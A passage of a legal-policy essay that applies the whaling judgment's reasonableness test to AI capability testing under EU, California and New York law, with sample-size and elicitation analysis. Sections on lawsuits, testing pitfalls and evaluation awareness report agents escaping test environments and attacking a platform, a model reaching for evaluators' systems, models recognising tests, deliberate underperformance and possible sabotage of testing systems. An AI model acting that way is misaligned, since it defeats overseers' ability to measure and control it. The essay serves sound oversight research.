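"State of the art" is vague, and most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories' testing to have internal validity (the result is not an accident of the test's setup), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes the same three standards in a framework text that marks which passages derive from the Code, and adds "appropriate safety margins".

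The Code also covers elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the methods must be at least state of the art, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match what likely misusers could do. If a model completes a certain cyberattack in 5 per cent of attempts, a company that lets it try once per test will report 5 per cent, while a criminal who lets it try ten times has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Under the Code, the company should test the model with as many attempts as the criminal could make.

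Developers can choose whether to sign the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may demonstrate compliance in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. But Article 55 requires a company that does not sign to show the Commission that its alternative is adequate. The AI Act states this burden explicitly, whereas the whaling judges were criticised for placing a similar one on Japan without saying so.

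The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through others, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate matters most in a dispute about test quality. If a company reports that its model cannot do something and the Commission's testers get the model to do it, the Commission has direct evidence that the company's test was weak. The judges in the whaling case had no such power and had to rely on Japan's documents and the experts' testimony.

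The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that any person or company can now file a complaint with the Office. But the Act gives outsiders no right to sue a developer over its tests, so a case depends on the Commission's willingness to act.

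### How an EU court would review the assessment

If the Commission finds that a company's tests fell short of Article 55 and fines it, the company can ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The company would therefore be the claimant, and the judges would review the Commission's assessment of the tests.

On complex technical questions, EU judges leave the authority's assessment in place unless they find a manifest error, meaning one serious enough to make the authority's conclusion implausible. *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) made this review stricter. The Commission had stopped Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, from buying a company that made machines for plastic bottles, because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its power over cartons to take over the market for those machines. The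 lower court annulled the decision because the evidence did not support the prediction. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment and held that judges must check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion.

This kind of review can examine scientific calculations more closely than the judges did in the whaling case. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of titanium dioxide powder as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. A scientific committee had relied on a study of rats, and it used the density of single particles to work out whether the dose had overloaded the animals' lungs. But the particles form clumps, which are less dense and so take up more room in the lungs than the committee had calculated. The judges therefore found its conclusion implausible,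 and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025.

EU judges also check how an authority reached its decision. In a 1991 case about customs duty on an electron microscope that a Munich university had imported, the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission partly because the experts the Commission had consulted lacked the necessary knowledge. A company fined under Article 55 could make the same argument if the Commission's testers did not understand its model. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

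Under both the Tetra Laval requirements and the ICJ's reasonableness test, judges ask whether the reasons and evidence can support the decision, even if they would have decided differently. Japan's fin whale target was too low by Japan's own calculation, so it would have been hard to defend before the EU courts too.

The main difference is who benefits from the judges' restraint. Japan had both designed the research and held the power to permit it, so the Court's refusal to second-guess scientific choices worked in Japan's favour. In an EU case, the restraint would favour the Commission. A company with a mediocre but defensible set of tests could meet the standard from the whaling case and still lose, because it would have to show that the regulator's criticism was untenable. The company would have some protection, since the Commission has to prove an infringement before it can impose a fine,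 and the judges have full power to cancel or change the fine.

If the Commission accepted weak tests, a court would probably never examine them. A person can challenge an EU decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually, which is very hard to show when the risk is to the public in general.

### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a company must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. AGORA's *California SB 53* summarises the duty as one to "implement and publish" the framework, so a company that publishes a framework but doesn't follow it breaks the law.

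California's *SB 53* sets no minimum standard for AI testing. A large developer must describe how it takes account of recognised standards and best practices, but it can choose its own methods. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller developers of frontier models only have to disclose basic facts, such as a model's intended uses. Large developers also send a state office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, but *SB 53* exempts these from public records requests, so outside scientists cannot check them.

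Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts at up to $1 million per violation. An employee can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but the law does not let competitors, researchers or members of the public sue over bad tests. The maximum penalty under the EU's AI Act is much larger, at $600 million for a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion.

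Another provision might let a court review test quality more directly. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and somebody shows that it can. To decide whether the statement was reasonable, a judge would have to ask what tests the company had run and whether they could support the claim. The judges in the whaling case asked a similar question about sample sizes, but here the question would arise only if the company had made a confident statement.

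New York has largely followed California. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court would have had to consider the risk itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Its required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

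New York differs in enforcement. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes how the state's Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services divide the work. That office can also make rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might use this power to specify what a good assessment involves, but the Act does not take effect until January 2027.

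### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should have an internal team check that the monitoring works and hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess it too. An independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

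The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They have set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired in December may also have little to measure a company against until the standards exist.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, so nobody can sue a company merely for breaking it. A state could still sue a company for deception under ordinary consumer law if the company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had. An auditor's report could also serve as evidence in a case brought on other grounds, much as the Scientific Committee's reviews did in the whaling case.

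### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer's tests measured its model's capabilities well enough. The most developed dispute about AI testing is California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in November 2026.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state alleges that hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, got out of a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little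 beyond public material and redacted messages.

The state's complaint is that OpenAI tested dangerous models in an insecure environment and failed to monitor them. The complaint does not centre on whether the tests measured the models' capabilities correctly. In the whaling case, Australia challenged the design of the research rather than its safety. The two issues are separate, because a well-designed experiment can still be carried out unsafely.

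One part of the suit is closer to the whaling judgment. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure conditions, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". To decide this, a judge would compare what the company said it did with what it actually did. The cover of the complaint lists claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, but none under SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because California's unfair competition law allows a plaintiff to rely on breaches of other laws.

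Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have sued OpenAI and four other companies under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on incidents in which agents acted without human control. The groups' position is weaker than the Attorney General's because private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property. That may be difficult for an organisation whose real objection is that a company's tests endanger everyone.

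The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has come closest to a dispute about a developer's own framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's allegation that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. That complaint concerns missing disclosure. In February 2026 the group had made a complaint that would be harder to judge, accusing OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that indirect tests had not shown this ability. A court would have had to decide what the framework meant and whether indirect tests were good enough, but under SB 53 the Midas Project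 cannot bring that case itself.

The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January over agents that broke out of test environments, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

A research exemption could decide these cases too. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company puts it on the market. The companies can argue that their experimental models were still at that stage. The Commission can answer that Article 55 also covers risks from developing models, and that the same companies already sell models with systemic risk. The exemption's wording favours the companies where the escaped model was not yet on sale. Stanciuc notes that legal experts have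 questioned whether the Act covers such incidents.

### Why a case between states is unlikely

Only states can be parties to a case at the International Court of Justice. A government that objected to OpenAI's tests would have to sue the United States and show that the United States itself had broken international law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, comes closest to creating a treaty duty to test. It calls for governments to require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate", but leaves them much freedom in how they deal with private companies. Members are to settle disputes about the convention through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, so one member cannot take another to the Court without its consent.

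A government might instead rely on the general duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. The advocacy groups' complaint mentions an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Australia could in theory argue that the United States did too little to prevent this. It would have to persuade the judges that the duty covers this kind of harm, and that reasonable care includes supervising how companies test their models.

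That argument would probably never reach the International Court of Justice. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China does not accept it either. A government that does accept the Court's jurisdiction can still narrow its acceptance, as Japan did in 2015.

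### The duty most like Article VIII

SB 53's requirement that a company follow its own framework most closely resembles Article VIII as the Court applied it. A large developer decides which dangers to test for and how, much as Japan chose JARPA II's objectives, and the Attorney General can then enforce the developer's framework.

Review under SB 53 is narrower, though, because it covers whether the company did what it promised, while the whaling judges also asked whether Japan's plan could achieve its purpose. Suppose a framework promises 50 written questions about viruses for every new model. A company that asks the 50 questions has complied, even if the answers reveal almost nothing about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If the framework instead promises to "determine whether the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon", a company that asks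 the same 50 questions may have broken its promise, because the answers cannot show whether the model gives that help. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to promise procedures and say little about what they are meant to find out.

Japan had less room to set modest objectives. It needed an exemption to kill whales at all, so its objectives had to be ambitious enough to justify killing 850 minke whales a year. A developer needs no exemption to train a model, and a modest framework puts it at little disadvantage in court as long as the framework covers the topics on California's list. Gogarty and Lawrence's worry about governments that write their own objectives is therefore more serious for SB 53 than it was for the ICRW. The European Code does more to address that worry, since a company that signs must follow its own framework and also meet the Code's standards for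 rigour and elicitation.

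## Applying the whaling test to an AI capability-testing programme

If a developer's tests came before a tribunal under one of these laws, the judges would have to work out what the tests could show. A developer usually starts from a harm it fears, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. Nobody can safely test for such a harm directly, so the developer chooses a stand-in, such as a set of exam questions, a simulated network to hack, or a harmless laboratory procedure that takes similar skills. It decides what score would warrant stronger safeguards, runs the test and compares the result with that score.

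### Why a weak test understates a model

A model may score low because it cannot do the task, or because it refused, ran out of time, lacked a tool or received a poor instruction. Good elicitation removes these other causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes the aim as finding the score a model could reach with about as much prompting, further training and computing power as a motivated bad actor would use.

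Small improvements in elicitation matter a great deal when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step of a six-step task right 70 per cent of the time will complete the whole task in about 12 per cent of attempts (0.7⁶). If a search tool raises the figure for each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the task in about 53 per cent of attempts (0.9⁶).

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites METR's finding that, on some agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. A company can therefore report a failed test honestly and still give readers the wrong idea of what its model can do.

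Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is, because models sometimes cheat. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Counting a stolen answer as a success would overstate the model's skill, so a sound programme needs someone to read the test records as well as the scores.

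### Ten people in each group

Suppose a company wants to find out whether its new model doubles novices' success at a hard technical task, from 20 to 40 per cent. It recruits 20 people with no relevant training. Ten may use only the internet, and ten may use the internet and the model. Two people succeed without the model and three succeed with it. The company announces that it found no significant difference and releases the model.

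This is research in the broad sense that the International Court of Justice accepted for JARPA II, so the dispute would be about whether the design is reasonable for the objective. The usual formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of people, *n*, that each group needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 20 to 40 per cent the formula gives 78, and other versions give slightly more, so the company needs about 80 people per group. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

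| Success rate with the model (20% without it) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 290 |
| 40% | 80 |
| 50% | 36 |
| 60% | 20 |

Ten people per group is too few. If two of the ten people without the model succeed, at least eight of the ten with it would have to succeed for Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, to show a significant difference. If the model doubles the success rate, the trial has only about a 6 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The rest of the time, the company would announce "no significant difference" even though the model was as dangerous as it had feared.

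A tribunal could reach this finding without preferring one scientist to another, because the company chose the objective and the formula is in the textbooks. It should still hear the company's explanation, but two possible explanations would not fit the stated objective. One is that the study was a pilot to find out whether the instructions are clear and how long the task takes, for which twenty people would be a sensible number. The other is that the company was looking only for a model that lets almost nine in ten novices succeed, for which ten people per group would be enough.

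The tribunal should be slower to criticise the 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, because both figures are conventions. They suit research in which a false alarm is the main worry, such as a trial that might lead doctors to prescribe a useless drug. In a safety test, missing a real danger is usually worse. With about 86 people per group, the company could accept a 20 per cent risk of a false alarm and cut the risk of missing a real doubling from 20 to 5 per cent. Under the Court's approach, the company would not have to choose that design merely because it is better, but it should be able to explain why it chose the conventional one.

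### No success in ten attempts

Companies also test models without human participants, by having the model attempt a task repeatedly. If it fails all *n* independent attempts, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This limit is about 26 per cent after ten failures and about 1 per cent after 300. A model that succeeds one time in five will fail ten attempts in a row about 11 per cent of the time, so ten failures are poor evidence that it cannot do the task.

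Even a 1 per cent success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the company wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that someone who makes ten attempts has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. It then needs about 584 test attempts without a success.

More attempts help only if the setup is sound. If the model lacked a tool it needed, 300 failures show only that it fails without that tool. Similarly, a larger catch would not have corrected the bias in Japan's sample of fin whales.

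### Better tools, more attempts, further training

The Court criticised Japan for failing to examine methods that might have reduced the killing. A reviewer applying the same test to a company would ask whether it had examined methods that might have raised the score. Its scientists could give the model better tools, allow it more attempts or train it further on similar tasks. In a trial with novices, they could also teach the participants to use the model well.

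The company's scientists would not have to adopt every method. Suppose they give the model 50 practice problems before the trial. It solves 12 through a plain chat window, 21 with a search tool, and 22 with the tool and two weeks of further training. The company gives its participants the search tool and skips the training. A critic might have wanted the training too, but the company has considered the alternatives and has a reason for its choice. If its scientists had used only the chat window, they would not know how much the search tool mattered.

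Two of the Court's reasons for expecting such an analysis apply well to AI testing. A company that says it has tested a model thoroughly implies that it has checked the alternatives, as Japan did when it claimed restraint. Elicitation techniques also keep improving, as non-lethal research techniques did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that someone may discover a better technique after a model's release, revealing that the safeguards were inadequate all along.

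*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety plans, looks for the same kind of reasoning. One company scored 50 per cent on whether its elicitation would match the efforts of likely attackers. It listed prompt engineering, further training and agentic tools, but gave no evidence that these would be enough. The Court criticised Japan's paper on non-lethal methods for much the same reason.

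### A real trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial very like the invented one, run in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

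The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is slightly fewer people than in the invented trial, even though the chance of detection is higher, because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement.

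The trial recruited participants as planned, but their success rates differed from the plan. Only 5 of the 76 people without the models (6.6 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 4 of the 77 with them (5.2 per cent). The 95 per cent range for the ratio of the second rate to the first runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial did not find a doubling but could not rule one out.

Hong and colleagues write that the trial was underpowered, with an estimated chance of about 36 per cent of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also report a later analysis that pooled all five tasks and suggested that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They add that the participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Everyone had four hours of training, but 40 per cent of the group with access to the models never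 uploaded an image to them. They warn against using the results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

This trial would probably pass the Court's test. The researchers published their assumptions, so critics can check them. In a companion study, for example, experts and experienced forecasters expected success rates of 12 and 27 per cent, for which the formula gives about 115 people per group rather than 75. A critic could fairly object to 75 on this basis, but the choice was not unreasonable, and nobody had expected rates as low as 6 per cent.

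The Court's comparison of targets with catches is more relevant to any follow-up trial. Japan kept the same targets after its catches collapsed, whereas Hong and colleagues said what their trial could no longer show and suggested larger pilot studies. Repeating the trial with 75 people per group and the same hard tasks would be much harder to defend, because detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent takes about 320 people per group.

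A company might also plan for 80 people per group but test only 45 because the release date has arrived. Its chance of detecting a doubling would then fall from 80 to about 55 per cent. It could keep recruiting, delay the release or report a weaker conclusion. The tribunal should object if the company does none of these and describes the result as though it had tested all 160 people.

Counting participants is not always enough to judge the size of a study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much AI models help novices with biology tasks on a computer. Its participants were ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with a scientific or technical background. The ten worked through many written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while most of the 47 did one longer task each.

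Ten people who each answer many questions provide more evidence than ten who each attempt one procedure, but less than the same number of independent answers would. If each person answers 100 questions and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 answers provide about as much evidence as 92 independent ones. A tribunal would need to know how the researchers allowed for this correlation before it could call the sample too small.

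### Outside reviewers

METR has already reviewed a developer's evidence in a way that resembles the Court's test. In May, METR (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, question framing and coarse answer options.

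METR could say this without claiming that the risk was high. It made the same distinction in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Similarly, a court that found a company's testing inadequate would not be ruling that the model was dangerous.

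No scholar appears to have applied the whaling judgment to AI testing. METR arrived at its criteria independently of the judgment. One criterion, in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, is whether a report provides adequate information to support its main claims. This is close to what the Court asked of Japan's Research Plan.

However, companies can usually decline outside review. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to AISI for testing in September 2026. AISI did test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release in November. Japan, by contrast, had to send its plan to the Scientific Committee, although it could then ignore the Committee's criticism.

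### Too many whales and too few tests

In its finding on minke whales, the Court restrained a government that gained both data and meat from a larger catch. A company testing for a dangerous capability instead has an incentive to test less, because more participants, more attempts and better elicitation cost money, take time and make the company more likely to find something that delays the release.

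The finding on fin whales is therefore the closer precedent. Japan planned to kill 50 a year, although by its own calculation one measurement required 131. The invented company's gap is larger, because it needs eight times as many people as it recruited.

A small sample also does more harm in the AI case. A study of too few fin whales gives an imprecise estimate of their age at maturity, and nobody gains much from the imprecision. A trial with too few novices usually finds no significant difference, which is the result the company wants. The company may then present that result as evidence of safety, even though the trial was too small to detect a difference reliably.

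A tribunal could also look at whether unexplained design choices all favour the same result. The Court noticed that Japan's unexplained choices consistently led to a target of about 850 minke whales. Suppose a company recruits few people for a test, gives them a plain chat window and sets a short time limit. Each of these choices makes the test less likely to detect a dangerous capability. A judge could want an explanation for the choices as a group without suspecting bad faith.

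The remedy is harder to apply to AI testing, though. When the Court found Japan's design unreasonable, Japan lost its permission to kill whales, so ending the study also ended the harm. But if a tribunal finds that a company's trial was too small, the model stays on the market unless the law lets someone withdraw it or makes its release depend on an adequate test. Cancelling the inadequate trial would only leave the public with less information. A useful order would have to require a better trial, and perhaps restrict the model until the company had run it.

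More testing is not always better, because it takes up participants' time. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent a combined total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. Realistic tests can also harm outsiders. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access because an attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened its controls.

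The minke finding has some use when a test puts outsiders at risk. A tribunal could then fairly ask whether the test has to be as large or as realistic as the company plans, and whether running it on a simulated internet would give nearly the same result.

### Modest objectives

The hypothetical company could avoid its difficulty by changing its objective. If it set out only "to collect novices' impressions of the model", 20 people would be plenty. Gogarty and Lawrence's complaint about self-chosen objectives therefore applies to AI testing too.

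But a company that lowers its objective can support only a weaker conclusion. If it merely collects impressions, it cannot justifiably tell customers or a regulator that its model does not double novices' success. A tribunal could compare the test with the claims the company based on it, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. If the company does little testing and makes few claims, the tribunal would need an external standard, such as the European one, to judge the test against.

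### No Scientific Committee and no settled method

The judges in the whaling case could draw on years of debate in the Scientific Committee, and neither side disputed the equation for the sample sizes. AI developers have no equivalent committee that reviews every programme, and there is no agreed point at which elicitation is sufficient. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) notes that testers can always find some way to improve a model's performance and calls the appropriate amount of effort an open question.

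This objection is weak for sample sizes, because the formula for comparing two groups is not specific to AI and medical researchers use it routinely. The Scientific Committee was also too divided over JARPA II to settle much for the judges, who relied heavily on the expert witnesses.

AI developers could call experts too, and a tribunal could appoint its own. *Scientific Fact-finding at the International Court of Justice* (2016) examines how the Court appoints and questions experts and looks to the World Trade Organization for better practices. Gogarty and Lawrence think the judges in the whaling case should have used their power to call experts directly. This power would matter more for AI, where the company's staff often know the model better than anyone else.

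The objection is stronger for elicitation. If one expert thinks two weeks of further training is enough and another wants two months, a judge has no textbook to consult. To get round this problem, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating every result as a lower bound and leaving a safety margin above it.

The company would also need to justify the size of the margin. It could gather evidence by retesting its previous model with the best elicitation techniques that outsiders have discovered since that model's release. If the old model's score rises from 20 to 35 per cent, a margin of five points for the new model looks too small. A tribunal could ask for that comparison without deciding how much elicitation is ideal.

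### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas the layers in a whale's ear plug are the same whoever counts them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation.

That figure does not measure how often the model changed its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit comes closer. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts. But cheema points out that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

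The problem is most serious for tests of how a model tends to behave. The safety organisation Apollo Research examined early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, because the model recognised tests so often (*where we are on evaluation awareness*, LessWrong post).

Capability tests are less exposed, because a model that recognises a test doesn't score lower unless it also holds back. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found by the end of 2025 that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when testers prompted them to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That evidence is now a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

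If a model does hold back, adding participants or attempts will not help, because the error is the same in every run. Other checks might help. Further training on the task makes it harder for a model to hide an ability. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, or alter it so that the model no longer treats the situation as a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access too, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, adds that developers have used models to debug the systems that test those same models, which gives a misaligned model a chance to sabotage those systems.

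A tribunal could therefore ask whether the company had looked for deliberate underperformance and what it found. Nobody can yet tell the judges how far to discount a score when the checks are inconclusive. In that case, the company would have to state a weaker conclusion, and a tribunal could enforce that requirement.

### Evidence that a company keeps secret

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how fast its models were improving. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers.

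A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full version. Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, though it accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, arguing that a reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from the committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

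Many courts make the same distinction and let judges and experts see trade secrets that the public cannot. A tribunal with that power could review evidence that METR had to leave out. If the company still withheld the evidence, the judges could decline to assume that a good explanation existed, as the Court did with Japan's missing calculations. However, outsiders could not fully check the judgment, which would be a real loss in a field where the experts disagree.

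How much must stay secret depends on the subject. Competitors would value knowing how fast a company improves its models, but not how many people took part in a novice trial. A company may have to keep details of a dangerous laboratory task confidential for safety, but it can still publish its sample size and how long participants used the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. METR had also secured the right to disclose that a company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. A tribunal could require at least that much to be disclosed publicly.

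### Four years is too long

The whaling case took almost four years, and no AI model stays current for nearly that long. During the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended. By the time a court ruled on whether a company had tested its model properly, few people might still be using the model.

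Some of the delay is due to the International Court of Justice rather than to this kind of review. The arbitrators in the sandeel dispute ruled about six months after the European Union asked for a tribunal. METR did its work at Anthropic in eleven weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it had the company's co-operation and did not have to hear two sides.

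A late ruling can still be useful if the company keeps using the same method. JARPA II ran for years under one Research Plan, so a judgment on the plan also settled what Japan could do the following season. A ruling that ten people per group are too few to detect a doubling would also apply to the company's next model. A ruling on elicitation would be less useful, because the techniques in dispute might be obsolete by the time of the judgment.

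A ruling also cannot undo harm that has already happened, or recall a model whose files anyone can download. For those risks, review has to come before release, ideally before the trial begins. A reviewer with the plan and the formula could find the flaw in the invented trial in a few minutes, while the company still had time to recruit another 140 people.
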